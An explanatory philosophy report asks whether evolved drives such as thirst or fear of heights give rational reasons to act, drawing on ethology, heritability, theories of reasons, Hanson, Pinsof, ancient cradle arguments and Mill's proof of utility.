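# Can instinct be a rational reason to act? The argument that evolved drives are always rational

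## What do "instinct", "reason" and "rational" mean in this debate?

Most people feel hunger, sexual desire, fear of death and the wish to look after their children without choosing or being taught to. Biologists explain these desires by natural selection, since ancestors who felt them left more descendants than those who did not. Some philosophers argue that such drives are always rational because evolution gave them to everyone. Others answer that a desire's origin, however well established, cannot justify acting on it. The dispute belongs to the philosophy of reasons, which studies what counts for and against an action, and it takes its facts from evolutionary biology and psychology.

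Part of the disagreement is about what these words mean, and an example helps to separate their senses. A woman walking a coastal path in poor light rounds a bend, and the ground ends half a metre in front of her. She jumps back before she has taken in what she saw. That evening she wonders whether her fear gave her a reason to jump or only made her jump.

### Fixed responses and inherited desires

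Someone might call either the jump or the fear an instinct, but they are different things. The jump is a fixed response, a movement that a particular sight triggers and that runs its course without thought. Roy (2026), in *Not so Basic Instinct*, gives the example of the greylag goose, which keeps making the motion of rolling a stray egg back to its nest even if the egg disappears halfway. The fear is a state that makes the walker want to avoid the edge. It outlasts the jump and keeps her away for the rest of the afternoon, but it doesn't determine how she does so.

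In this report, an instinct is an inherited disposition to want or do certain things that needs no teaching or deliberation. An evolved drive is a lasting motive, such as hunger or fear of death, that exists because it helped ancestors survive and reproduce. The debate about rationality is mostly about drives, because a person can follow a drive, resist it or plan around it, and it makes sense to ask which she should do. People don't ask whether a sneeze is justified, and the same may be true of the jump.

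Both senses of "instinct" appear in a theory that the American animal psychologist Wallace Craig proposed in 1918. He argued that an animal enters a restless state, an appetite or an aversion, which lasts until some stimulus arrives or goes away, and that a rigid, reflex-like reaction then ends the episode. According to Dhein's *In Defense of Instinct Concepts*, Edward Tolman, who ran rats through mazes, adopted the restless states as the "ultimate drives" behind all behaviour, while the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz kept the word "instinct" for the closing reaction alone.

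Evolved drives overlap with what Shaw (2020), in *Desire and What it's Rational to Do*, calls basic desires. A basic desire is a desire for something for its own sake that arises without a decision and pushes a person to act. It can be a standing disposition, like the walker's general dread of heights, or a passing episode, like the surge of dread on the path. But Shaw's category also includes desires that people acquire during their lives, such as wanting to accumulate money or to visit Mars. An acquired desire can feel as raw as hunger, and people can't tell by introspection alone which of their desires evolved.

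It is also easy to misdescribe what a drive aims at. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), objected to naming instincts after the purposes they serve, such as self-preservation. On his account, a cat avoids falling from walls without any notion of life or death. Its nervous system produces separate reactions to mice, dogs, water and drops, "as fatal as sneezing", and the naturalist groups them under one heading for convenience. He thought people were similar, since hardly anyone eats for the sake of utility and most eat because the food tastes good. This matters for any argument that begins from "the drive to survive". The walker may have inherited a fear of drops, a disgust at rot and a few dozen other dispositions that together tend to keep people alive, and survival may be the biologist's summary of them. Human beings do also have the idea of death, and can fear death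 itself. James allowed for something of the kind, since he held that an animal with a memory stops acting blindly once it has seen where an impulse leads.

William McDougall, in *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (1908), gave the definition that best fits the idea of a drive. On his account, an instinct is an inherited disposition to notice objects of a certain class, feel a particular emotion on perceiving them, and act towards them in a particular way, or at least have an impulse to. He thought experience could change what triggers an instinct and which movements express it, but not the emotion at its centre. So the walker might come to dread icy roofs as well as cliffs, and learn to grip a rail where she once leapt, but her fear would be the same.

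### Is "instinct" a sound scientific concept?

Psychologists adopted the word "instinct" widely but disagreed about how many instincts people have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), more than 600 articles and books on the subject appeared in the United States and England between 1900 and 1920, and lists of human instincts ran from two items to 110. James's list of about forty included an impulse to conceal love affairs. In 1919 Knight Dunlap, a social psychologist, complained that his colleagues grouped behaviour by what it achieves and then mistook the grouping for a discovery. One writer had posited an instinct of pugnacity and inferred that war will always be necessary. The argument about evolved drives makes a similar inference, from a label for what people tend to do to a conclusion about how they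 must live.

The concept returned through ethology, the study of animal behaviour as a product of evolution, which Lorenz and the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen founded around the time of the Second World War. They counted behaviour as innate if it had a constant form, was typical of the species, and appeared complete in animals that had grown up alone and without practice. Their main tool was the deprivation experiment, in which, for example, an experimenter rears a songbird from the egg without letting it hear its own species. If it sings the species' song the following spring, the song counts as innate. Lorenz distinguished sharply between innate and learned behaviour. He held that experience could not change instinctive patterns, as Ingo Brigandt explains in *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz*.

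In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked both the distinction between innate and learned behaviour and the deprivation experiments used to draw it. He argued that such an experiment shows only that a bird's song can develop without whatever the experimenter removed, not that it develops without help from the environment. He also collected cases in which supposedly fixed patterns depended on feedback from the animal's surroundings, even in animals reared in isolation. His deeper complaint was that once a behaviour was labelled "innate", nobody asked how it developed. Tinbergen largely agreed, and by 1963 he was calling this use of the word "heuristically harmful". Lorenz conceded that no trait is innate in itself but kept his distinction, arguing that some of the information that fits an animal to its world is inherited. Ostriches, for example, hatch with calluses already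 at the points where their legs will press the ground.

Dhein argues that critics have stretched Lehrman's case too far. It concerns how behaviour develops, which is a separate question from how the adult animal produces it. A scientist can study the nerve circuits an adult toad uses to shoot out its tongue without knowing how the toad came to have them. Some researchers still find instinct concepts useful for such work. Dhein's best example is a 2018 model by Wolf and colleagues that uses Lorenz's picture of reservoirs filling and draining to explain how desert ants keep track of the distance they have walked. Critics also charge that scientists who find one mark of instinct assume the others are present. Dhein replies that scientists can treat the others as hypotheses and test them.

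That seems a fair defence of the concept as a research tool, but it doesn't justify drawing conclusions from the label "instinct". Lehrman's criticism has limited consequences for the debate about rationality, because he did not deny that natural selection shaped what animals want. He undermined the idea that calling the fear of heights an instinct shows that it is fixed. Nobody has to teach a child an instinct, but experience may still play a large part in how it develops.

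### Inherited, universal, adaptive then, adaptive now

People often treat one mark of instinct as evidence of the others, and scientists do it too. The behavioural biologist Patrick Bateson counted at least six meanings of "innate" in 1991, and he and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later found 26 candidate definitions, eight of which survived their scrutiny. In 2009, Griffiths and colleagues gave people descriptions of birdsong and found that evidence that a song was fixed, typical of the species, or useful was enough on its own to make them more willing to call it innate. Knobe and Samuels gave the same descriptions to a fairly small sample of scientists in 2013 and found the same pattern.

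A drive may be inherited, universal, adaptive in our ancestors' time or adaptive now, and none of these properties guarantees the others. Everyone who grows up near fire believes that it burns, but nobody inherits that belief. The sickle-cell gene variant is inherited but far from universal. It harms people who have two copies and persists because a single copy protects against malaria, though that protection is little use to a carrier who lives where there is no malaria. McDougall gives a good example of a drive that has outlived its usefulness, the terrier's yapping when it sights a rabbit. Its wild ancestors hunted in packs, and the noise brought the others to help. When a terrier hunts alone, the noise mainly helps the rabbit escape.

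The word "heritable" causes a confusion of its own. People use it loosely for whatever passes down through genes. In genetics it has a narrower meaning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* sets out in its simplest form like this. Measure how much a trait varies across a population and call that variance P. Split it into the part due to genetic differences, G, and the part due to differences in environment, E, so that

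P = G + E, and heritability = G / P.

The result lies between 0 and 1. It describes differences within a population at a particular time, not what produced the trait in any one person. Geneticists add further terms because genes and environments interact.

*How Heritability Misleads about Race* (Block, 1996) explains that genes cause people to grow five fingers on each hand in any normal environment, yet the heritability of finger number is "almost certainly very low". Suppose that a hundred people all have genes for ten fingers, and four of them have each lost one in an accident. The average is 9.96 and the variance, P, is 0.0384. All of that variance comes from the accidents, so the genetic variance, G, is zero, and so is heritability, which is G/P. If nobody had lost a finger, P would also be zero and heritability would be undefined. Block also describes the reverse case, in which a trait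 is highly heritable but not genetically determined. When only women wore earrings, the heritability of wearing one was high because the difference between wearers and non-wearers matched a difference in chromosomes.

A fear of sheer drops could easily be like finger number, with low heritability even though it evolved. This would happen if almost everyone had the fear and the differences between bold and timid people came mainly from upbringing and bad falls. Selection can itself lower heritability. Breeders use the formula R = h² × S, where S measures how strongly they select, h² is heritability and R is how far the next generation shifts, so selection changes a trait only while heritable differences remain. Once a gene variant has spread to the whole population, it no longer contributes to any difference. A heritability figure, high or low, therefore will not settle whether evolution gave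 everybody a drive, because that is a claim about the drive's origin.

### What kind of reason was the fear?

Philosophers use "reason" in several ways, and the walker's question doesn't distinguish between them. An explanatory reason is a fact that explains why someone acted, whether or not it favours the act. The walker's fear was an explanatory reason for her jump, and her descent from creatures that kept away from edges was a more distant one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, the usual starting point is a contrast between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is the consideration a person acted on. When the walker turns inland ten minutes later because she thinks the cliff edge looks soft, its softness is her motivating reason. It is less clear that she had one when she jumped, and some philosophers hold that a person acts for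 a reason only if she can stand back from an impulse and consider it.

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act. The fact that another step would have killed her counted in favour of jumping back, whatever she was thinking. The same fact can both favour an act and move someone to do it. In an example from Alvarez (2008), someone who needs iron eats more spinach because of that need, which also favours eating it. But a person can also be moved by a mistaken belief, or be unaware of a normative reason to act. If the dark gap on the path had been a patch of wet slate, the walker would have kept away from it because she took it for a drop, though there was no drop to avoid. If the turf where she stopped to admire the view had been an overhang with nothing beneath it, she would have had an excellent normative reason to move without knowing it.

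So when she asks whether the fear gave her a reason, she is asking whether it counts in favour of jumping, not whether it explains the jump, which it plainly does. One answer is that only the drop counts in favour of jumping, and that it would count just as much for a walker who felt nothing. A rival answer is that the drop matters only because she wants to go on living, so the reason must involve something she wants. A third candidate is her evolutionary history, which seems odd at first because, if asked why she stepped back, she might mention the drop or her fear but would be unlikely to mention her ancestry.

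Normative reasons are usually defeasible, meaning that other considerations can outweigh or weaken them. If a child has slipped onto a shelf just below the edge, the danger is still a reason to keep back, but the child's need outweighs it. If the walker is wearing a rope that will certainly hold, most of the reason to keep back has gone. Shaw makes the same allowance for basic desires. A sudden wish for something sweet can make it rational to choose the sweet snack, but not once the person learns of a serious health problem. The claim that an evolved drive "always" gives a reason could therefore mean that it always gives some reason to act or, much more boldly, that this reason is always strong enough to make the act rational.

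### What it means to call an instinct rational

Calling the walker's fear rational could mean that it helps her achieve something she wants. Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends. The walker wants to live, and stepping back serves that end, so stepping back is instrumentally rational. A parachutist who has checked her equipment and come to the cliff to jump may feel the same fear, but stepping back is a poor means to what she wants. Instrumental rationality is a standard for the steps people take towards their ends and not for the ends themselves, so if a drive supplies the end, we cannot use this standard to assess the drive.

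Structural rationality is having beliefs, desires and intentions that fit together. Suppose the walker is on a glass viewing platform. She believes it will hold, fully intends to cross and knows that crossing means stepping forward, but does not intend to step forward. She is irrational to combine these attitudes, whatever the reasons for and against crossing. A fear considered by itself has nothing to conflict with, so on this standard too it is hard to see how a drive could be rational simply by being the drive it is.

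Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons one has, including reasons about which ends to pursue. A drive can itself meet or fail this standard, because there may or may not be good reason to want what it makes us want. The phrase "the reasons one has" matters because Shaw distinguishes what is rational, which depends on the agent's own perspective, from what is correct, which depends on the total balance of normative reasons. In an example Shaw borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams, someone mistakes a glass of petrol for beer and drinks it. Her act makes sense given what she believes, but petrol is still the wrong thing to drink. The walker who shrinks from wet slate in the dusk is in the same position. Philosophers have not settled whether being rational consists in responding to reasons as they appear to the agent or only in keeping one's attitudes coherent,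 and Shaw's account leaves the question open.

A trait is adaptive if it raises fitness, the expected success of its bearers in leaving copies of their genes to later generations. Biologists sometimes call a choice rational because it maximises fitness, but whether a trait is adaptive ordinarily depends on averages over many lives, not on what any one creature has reason to do. James noticed this difference in fish. He observed that there are "more worms unattached to hooks than impaled upon them", so a fish with an impulse to bite at every worm will usually benefit from it. The impulse is still adaptive in a fish that bites a hooked worm, even though biting harms that fish.

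## What is the argument that evolved drives are always rational?

Anyone who says that evolved drives are always rational has to account for a fish that bites a baited hook. The fish inherited its impulse to bite from ancestors that did well by biting worms, but now the impulse is about to kill it. A defender of the claim could reply that people are unlike fish, or that the bite was rational but unlucky. Either reply depends on some view about how a drive's history bears on whether to follow it now.

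A human case is easier to work with. A patient is waiting for an operation under general anaesthetic, an hour away. Her surgeon has told her to drink nothing, because an unconscious person can breathe in fluid that comes up from the stomach. She is very thirsty, and there is a glass of water by the bed. Thirst is about as clear an example of an evolved drive as there is, so if such drives are always rational, it should be rational for her to drink. The basic argument goes like this:

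1. Evolution gave people thirst.
2. It is always rational to act on a drive that evolution gave people.
3. So it is always rational to act on thirst.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and few people would dispute premise 1. The difficulty is premise 2, the bridge premise, which connects a fact about evolution to a conclusion about what there is reason to do. George Felis's *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory* (2009) describes a widespread presumption that nobody can supply such a connection, because a scientific theory of human nature supports factual claims but not conclusions about value. People who like the argument therefore tend to add another fact about evolved drives to make premise 2 look stronger. Five such additions are common, and they lead to quite different arguments.

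### Five versions of the argument

The simplest version appeals to the fact that everyone has the drive.

1. Everyone gets thirsty.
2. If everyone has a drive, it is rational to act on it.
3. So it is rational to act on thirst.

Premise 2 is a claim about which ends are worth having, so "rational" here must mean substantively rational. Agreement might be some evidence that an end is worth having, but everyone could share a mistake, just as nearly everyone sees the same optical illusions. This version of the argument appears mostly in informal debate, when someone defends a choice as "only human nature".

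A more ambitious version tries to show that nobody is in a position to criticise an evolved drive.

1. All our values come from evolution, including any value we might use to criticise a drive.
2. A value can count against a drive only if it comes from somewhere else.
3. So nothing counts against acting on thirst.
4. If nothing counts against acting on a drive, it is rational to act on it.
5. So it is rational to act on thirst.

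This argument needs two bridge premises, 2 and 4, and "rational" again means substantively rational. Both premises look doubtful. The patient's wish to survive the operation presumably evolved too, and it counts against drinking the water. Premise 4 treats a lack of objections as a reason in favour. There is no objection to the patient counting the ceiling tiles, but that gives her no reason to do it.

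Other people point to how long selection has had to remove bad designs.

1. Over many generations, creatures that felt thirst left more descendants than creatures that did not.
2. A drive that helped our ancestors leave descendants will serve us well now.
3. So it is rational to act on thirst.

Here "rational" means instrumentally rational, meaning that the drive is a good means to some end. But the drive's history is evidence only that it helped the patient's ancestors leave descendants, and she wants to get through the afternoon. Her distant ancestors also never had a general anaesthetic. The bridge premise therefore has to assume that selection favoured the things she wants, and that her circumstances are enough like her ancestors'.

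Then there is the thought that we can't help having the drives we have.

1. People cannot help getting thirsty.
2. Nobody is irrational for something she cannot help.
3. So a thirsty person is not irrational to drink.

The bridge premise is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because premise 1 is about feeling thirsty and the conclusion is about drinking. The patient can't help feeling thirsty, but she can choose not to drink. If she couldn't, her drinking would be more like a sneeze, which is neither rational nor irrational. So "rational" would have to mean only "beyond criticism", which is weaker than instrumental, structural or substantive rationality. Like the appeal to human nature, this argument comes up mainly in conversation, often about sex or anger.

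The last version applies only to drives that keep people alive.

1. A person has to be alive to achieve any of her goals.
2. Anyone who has a goal has a reason to take the necessary means to it.
3. So anyone who has a goal has a reason to stay alive.

This argument has the most defensible bridge premise of the five, because premise 2 is close to the ordinary idea of instrumental rationality. But premise 1 is too strong. A mother who wants her children to be financially secure can buy life insurance that will provide for them after her death. The argument also does not support sexual desire or the wish for children, and in the patient's case it supports not drinking the water.

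The nearest thing to a published form of the survival argument is in an essay by the writer Jamie Freestone, mainly about artificial intelligence. He holds that self-perpetuation is a precondition of every other behaviour, since anything that fails to keep itself going will disappear before it can do anything else. One of his examples is a bacterium that lives inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The bacteria release a signalling protein and light up only when enough of them have gathered to raise its concentration. The light hides the squid's outline from predators below, and the squid supplies the bacteria with sugar. Freestone thinks it would be backward to treat survival as a by-product of the glow, because the glow exists only as a way of surviving and copying genes. However, he also doubts that organisms have real purposes at all, and he admits that his principle is a tautology. We can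 infer from it only what is likely to be around later. He would have to add something like premise 2 to show that anyone has a reason to stay alive.

### Hanson on adaptation as the deepest value

Among current writers, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, comes closest to defending the claims that all our values come from evolution and that selection has tested them. He argues that adaptation underlies everything else we value and that we should mostly work with evolution instead of resisting it, but he doesn't say that evolved drives are always rational.

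In *Your Deepest Value is Adaption*, Hanson begins with ordinary likes. When someone's taste in friends or food changes, she can notice what else changed at the time and work out what she was really after, such as friendliness or spice. Other tastes form early and hardly change. A person may regard music as one of her fundamental values, having forgotten that she got into it after people praised her for being musical. Hanson thinks her interest would probably fade if the attention stopped, but it is unlikely to stop, so she never finds this out. He thinks the two cases are not fundamentally different, because the second influence is just slower and harder to notice. He then argues that the slowest and largest influence on our choices is evolution, both genetic and cultural, which favors adaptive choices over maladaptive ones. He concludes that adaptation is a person's deepest value, if anything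 is.

Hanson has also advised people to "make peace with Darwin", an idea he models on the advice to make peace with God. He suggests that people who give the religious advice might mean that God is too powerful to fight, that his authority is legitimate, or that any value you could use to justify fighting him came from him, and he understands it better than you do. Hanson argues similarly that evolution is so powerful in the long run that anyone who wants something they love to last should combine it with practices that help a culture and its people spread, since cultures without such practices disappear. He adds that every value or mental process a person might use to oppose evolution is a product of it. Hanson grants that evolution is blind in many ways, but he thinks it has also responded to much that we don't notice, so our inherited package of habits and values may be better than it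 looks.

Hanson offers no counterpart to God's legitimate authority, the only consideration on the list that would make resistance wrong rather than futile or ill-informed. The argument about evolved drives needs something like it. His appeal to power gives a reason only to people who want something to last. His appeal to origins runs into the patient's problem, that two desires can come from the same source and still conflict.

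Hanson concedes much of this in *On Evolved Values*, a post from December 2021. He allows that you might decide you don't much care about winning the evolutionary game and would rather pursue the values you have. He predicts that people like you will then make up a shrinking share of the future, but he doesn't identify any mistake in accepting that outcome.

Hanson makes an important exception to his advice. He believes that evolution is currently "unusually broken", so conscious analysis is now unusually good at working out what is adaptive, compared with following inherited values and instincts. His worry is mainly about culture. People can test a fishing method by counting the catch, but a norm that a whole community shares is properly tested only when communities with different norms grow or die. Health, wealth and peace have made it rare for cultures to die, while values have been changing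 faster, and he sees falling birth rates as a sign that modern culture has become less adaptive. In October 2026 he wrote that civilisations may keep falling and rising unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

Hanson offers the nearest thing to a current defence of trusting evolution, but he warns against trusting inherited instincts too much just now. His position is consistent, because he cares about adaptation and values instincts only as a means to it. But he can't be cited as defending the claim that evolved drives are always rational.

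### Is adaptation a value at all?

Several readers objected that Hanson had mistaken a process for a value. One reader of *Your Deepest Value is Adaption* replied that adaptation is a mechanism for sorting values, not something people value. Another pointed out that the musician seems to be after social status, which would make status her core value. This looks right, because the musician enjoys praise and would change her habits if it stopped. Nobody responds to adaptation in that way. If thirst stopped helping people leave descendants, the patient would be just as thirsty. Selection might eventually produce a population that felt less thirst without changing any individual's desires. Hanson's argument is stronger for culture, since people do copy the habits of others who seem successful, but the success is still what attracts them.

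Readers also objected that evolution gave us many drives that operate at different times, not a single drive to reproduce from which the rest follow. Hanson more or less agrees. In *On Evolved Values* he describes human desires as a big, opaque mess, and predicts that our distant descendants will come to value having descendants directly, since a simple, abstract goal would guide them better in changing environments. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. But if people will value reproduction directly only after much more evolution, it is hard to see how adaptation can already be their deepest value. One reader also cited the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who came to see himself as a bundle of genes with competing interests. A man passes his X chromosome only to his daughters, so a gene on it could spread by causing him to have more daughters, even if his other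 genes spread less as a result.

Another problem is that there is no single measure of evolutionary success. By number of offspring, cockroaches do better than whales, and worker bees, which mostly have none, do very badly. By how long a species lasts, horseshoe crabs are among the winners. If the measure is the survival of genes, they too are eventually replaced. Biologists can choose whichever measure suits the question they are studying, and copies of genes is a standard one. But they choose a measure to explain things, not to recommend them, so their choice doesn't tell a person how to live. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises a related puzzle, which is from whose perspective cultural drift is a problem. Saying that it's a problem for members of the culture, who don't want it to die out, relies on their attachment to the culture, and Hanson wants them to look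 at the culture from outside.

His exception drew the objection that if selection no longer corrects our mistakes, nothing corrects conscious analysis either, and our analysis may become increasingly consistent while losing touch with the facts. A defender of Hanson could answer that people can still study the conditions under which selection works well and notice that those conditions no longer hold. This may show that something has gone wrong, but it is less clear that people could work out from it what to do instead.

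### Pinsof's rational animal

The evolutionary psychologist David Pinsof makes the bolder claim that natural selection produces rational animals. *We Are Confused, Maladapted Apes Who Need Enlightenment* reports his view that if you show him an animal that has survived and reproduced in a hostile environment for millions of years, he will show you "a rational animal."

He argues that people really want status, power, sex and resources, pursue them skilfully, and look foolish only if we take their stated goals at face value. He rejects the idea that most of the world's problems come from ignorance and bad reasoning. Someone who shares a slogan and gives nothing to the cause has done little for justice, but she has gained a good reputation with little effort. He thinks even well-known biases are useful, since confirmation bias helps people find arguments to persuade others and overconfidence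 helps them win friends.

"Rational" in this claim means instrumentally rational, and only relative to the hidden goals. Pinsof's argument therefore can't show that the goals themselves are worth pursuing, and he, or at least his expositor, calls them grubby. The argument also risks circularity. If we infer what people want from what they do, then whatever they do will look like a good way of getting it. Pinsof can reply that evolutionary theory gives independent grounds for expecting people to want status and sex, but this helps only if the theory also rules out some behaviour.

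The phrase about surviving for millions of years has a further problem, because only a lineage can survive that long, and it can do so while some of its members bite on hooks. Telmo Pievani, in *Flat Earthers on a Cruise*, takes nearly the opposite view of what evolution has done to us, and gives the example of people who choose impulsively when patience would bring them more. Pinsof could reply that impulsiveness is beneficial on average, or once was, but that would not help the patient if she picks up the glass.

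### Some reason or decisive reason

The claim that evolved drives are always rational can mean two things. On the weak reading, an evolved drive to do something always gives a person some reason to do it. On the strong reading, it always gives her a decisive reason, one that outweighs any reasons against it, so acting on the drive is always the rational thing to do.

The weak reading fits the patient's case well enough, since her thirst counts in favour of drinking but the danger counts more heavily against it. The strong reading does not fit, and the problem is general because evolved drives conflict. The patient is both thirsty and afraid of dying. If acting on each drive were always the rational thing to do, she ought both to drink the water and not to drink it, which is impossible.

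A defender could say that only the strongest drive counts, but thirst may be stronger than fear when she reaches for the glass, and that doesn't make it wise to drink. He could weigh the drives by how well they serve her survival, but then survival is the standard and the drives are only rough guides to it. Or he could say that acting on an evolved drive is always rationally permissible, even if it isn't required. This avoids the contradiction, since she may do either. But she believes that drinking could kill her, and she cares more about living than about her dry mouth. If she drinks anyway, she fails by her own standards, and it is hard to call that permissible.

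None of the five versions comes close to supporting the strong reading. The survival argument supports a reason to stay alive, but that reason is only as strong as the goals that depend on staying alive. A drive's long record of success under selection might support a presumption in its favour, but a surgeon's warning, for example, can defeat that presumption.

Even the weak reading may depend less on evolution than it seems to. Some medicines dry the mouth and make people crave water their bodies don't need. Suppose a patient's thirst comes entirely from such a medicine and feels just like ordinary thirst. If ordinary thirst gives her some reason to drink because it is unpleasant, or because she wants the water, the thirst from the medicine gives her the same reason. Anyone who thinks evolved thirst gives her a further reason has to explain what that reason is.

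## Does a drive become rational because everyone has it?

A craving caused by a medicine may feel just like thirst, but only people who take the medicine have it, while everybody gets thirsty. Perhaps this difference is the further reason that a defender of evolved thirst needs. A desire that the whole species shares can't be a personal quirk, and it seems arrogant to suppose that everyone is wrong about what to want. Greek philosophers were already debating this argument in the fourth century BC, and they stated it more carefully than most people who rely on it now.

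### What all creatures pursue

Eudoxus of Cnidus, a mathematician and astronomer who knew Plato, held that pleasure is the highest good. Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, summarised his reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. All creatures, rational and non-rational, aim at pleasure.
2. Each creature finds its own good, just as it finds its own food.
3. Whatever is good for all creatures, and is what they all aim at, is the highest good.
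4. So pleasure is the highest good.

The comparison with food makes premise 2 attractive because animals mostly pick out what nourishes them. But a drive for food can also harm an animal, as when a fish takes a baited hook.

Eudoxus also argued that because all creatures avoid pain, its opposite should be something to choose. He added that nobody asks what the point of feeling good is, and that a just act is more worth choosing if it is also pleasant. Aristotle thought this last argument showed only that pleasure is one good among others. Plato had used the same kind of reasoning to argue that pleasure can't be the highest good, because a pleasant life is better with wisdom than without it, and nothing could improve the highest good. Aristotle also remarks that people believed Eudoxus more for his character than for his arguments, because he was so self-controlled that nobody suspected him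 of defending his own appetites.

Aristotle, however, defended the inference that whatever all creatures aim at is good, and he thought the philosophers who rejected it were talking nonsense. "What everyone believes really is true," he wrote, and anyone who attacks such a belief will hardly have anything more credible to offer. He allowed that the objection might have some force if only senseless creatures had the desire, but replied that intelligent creatures have it too.

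Aristotle's defence moves from desires to beliefs, but thirst is not a belief that water is good. He seems to treat an intelligent creature's pursuit of something as a sort of judgement that the thing is good. If so, a desire has authority because people who can think about it still endorse it, and a patient who has thought about her operation does not endorse her thirst. His point about credibility is better. It puts the burden of proof on whoever rejects a universal desire, and the surgeon's warning easily meets that burden in the patient's case. It would be much harder to find anything more credible than the conviction that pain is bad.

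### Arguments from the cradle

A desire that everyone has may still be learned. Later schools therefore looked at newborns, who had not yet been taught anything, and scholars call the resulting arguments "cradle arguments". In Cicero's *De Finibus*, a set of dialogues from 45 BC about the highest good, a Roman named Torquatus speaks for the followers of Epicurus. He says that every animal seeks pleasure and recoils from pain as soon as it is born, and continues to do so as long as it remains "unperverted". Epicurus thought the goodness of pleasure needed no more proof than the heat of fire or the sweetness of honey. Torquatus is less confident, and thinks Epicureans should argue for it because so many philosophers have denied it.

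The word "unperverted" protects the argument from counterexamples. If a grown woman prefers duty to pleasure, an Epicurean can reply that something has corrupted her, but he then needs a way to distinguish corruption from growing up.

The Stoics drew a different conclusion from the behavior of infants. In Cicero, the Stoic spokesman Marcus Cato argues that infants want what keeps them healthy, and reject the opposite, before they have ever felt pleasure or pain. He concludes that their first impulse must be attachment to themselves. In *Vitae philosophorum*, his lives of the philosophers, Diogenes Laertius reports an argument from the Stoic Chrysippus that nature was unlikely to make a living thing and then leave it hostile or indifferent to its own constitution. The Stoics considered pleasure a by-product of finding what suits one's nature. Observation seems unlikely to settle this dispute,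 because a baby reaching for milk fits both accounts. James had a similar worry when he complained that naturalists name instincts after the purposes they serve.

The Stoics then took a step that the Epicureans did not. They said that plants live without impulses and that animals live naturally by following theirs, but that human beings also have reason, which "supervenes to shape impulse scientifically", as Diogenes Laertius puts it. Cato says that a person first preserves herself, then learns to select what accords with her nature and reject what doesn't, then does this by settled habit, and finally does it with full understanding. At this last stage she first grasps what is good, which is the harmony of her choices, and she values it far above the things she first wanted. Cato says instinct introduces us to wisdom, which then becomes dearer to us than instinct, as a new friend can become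 dearer than the person who introduced them.

The Stoics start from a universal drive but deny that its objects are good. Health and freedom from pain are "preferred", so a person has grounds to choose them, but they make no difference to her happiness. Cato gives the example of an archer whose real end is to do everything he can to aim straight. Hitting the target is "to be chosen" but not "to be desired". A Stoic in the hospital bed would leave the water alone to survive, and would think she had done well even if she died under the anaesthetic. This is close to the opposite of the view that evolved drives are always rational.

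Cicero rejected both arguments. Against the Epicureans he replied that animals make no judgements, and that a creature can be wrong even if nobody has corrupted it. He compared this to two bent sticks, one that somebody bent and one that grew that way. The reply works equally well against anyone who trusts a drive because nobody taught it.

Ward (2024), in *The Appeal to Nature in Cicero's De finibus*, finds two tests in Cicero's criticisms. The end that a philosopher draws from nature must suit adults, and it must connect plausibly to the impulse he started from. Cicero thinks the Epicureans fail both, because babies want pleasant sensations, while Epicurus told adults that the highest pleasure is the absence of pain. He thinks the Stoics fail the second, because a baby cares about its whole self, body included, and the Stoic sage cares only about virtue. Ward admits that this is unfair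 to the Stoics, since Cicero ignores their theory of how self-concern develops and widens as a person matures. Cicero is gentler with a third school, the followers of Antiochus, who kept bodily goods as a lesser part of the human end. Their spokesman in Cicero claims that anyone who denied that every animal loves itself would not get a hearing.

Still, the repair Ward suggests on the Stoics' behalf weakens the case for instinct. If an impulse has to develop for twenty years before it points to anything worth pursuing, much of the guidance comes from whatever directs that development. Ward thinks Cicero saw this and looked for the human end in education instead of the cradle.

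### From universal to inborn

Comparing societies that teach different things can also help separate nature from teaching. The economist Bryan Caplan (1995) did this in *In Defense of Instinct*, which he posted to a mailing list for admirers of the novelist Ayn Rand, who held that people are born with no built-in emotional responses. He argued that people have an innate leaning towards what he called Hobbesian egoism, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. They want survival, comfort and sex for themselves, and make an exception only for blood relatives.

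Caplan's evidence was the mismatch between what societies preach and what they do. Christians fought wars of conquest against other Christians and enslaved them. Marxist rulers who preached equality soon had limousines and caviar. If moral convictions produced behaviour, societies with different convictions should have behaved differently, and he thought they mostly hadn't. He added that animals which don't try to survive leave few offspring, and that care for relatives is the exception evolutionary theory predicts.

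A belief or behaviour can be universal without being inborn. People everywhere believe that fire burns because they learn it, and people in every society could likewise have worked out separately that plunder is sometimes profitable. Comparing societies helps to rule out moral teaching as the cause of a behaviour, but not circumstances that all societies share, so Caplan's argument depends heavily on his evolutionary point. Another member of the list, Eyal Mozes, denied that the pattern existed. He pointed out that the Spanish conquistadors risked scurvy and battle for distant gains, and that people throughout history have thrown away their lives for a tribe or a leader. If he is right, self-sacrifice is roughly as widespread as plunder, and Caplan's method would imply that it is inborn too. Richard Dempsey objected to the word "instinct", which he reserved for behaviour that an animal cannot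 decline, such as the Arctic tern's migration.

Caplan used universality as evidence of where a behaviour comes from, and he never concluded that egoism is justified. He wrote that people must question their instincts as they question their culture, and in an earlier post he said only that our urges will sometimes coincide with what is right. Anyone who also uses universality to justify a behaviour would have to justify slavery the same way.

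### From desired to desirable

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill argued from what everyone wants to what is worth wanting. He conceded that nobody can prove claims about ultimate ends in the ordinary sense of "prove". But the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. In the same way, he thought, the "sole evidence" that a thing is desirable is that people desire it. He concluded that because each person desires her own happiness, her happiness is a good to her, and the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together.

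Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, thought the mistake was so obvious that he wondered how Mill had missed it. "Visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means worth desiring, as "detestable" means deserving to be detested. The fact that people desire happiness shows that they can desire it, but not that it is worth desiring, because people also have bad desires. Moore also pointed out that Mill elsewhere ranks one object of desire as "better and nobler" than another, which would make no sense if desiring a thing were enough to make it good. The patient desires the glass of water by the bed, but it is not desirable for the next hour.

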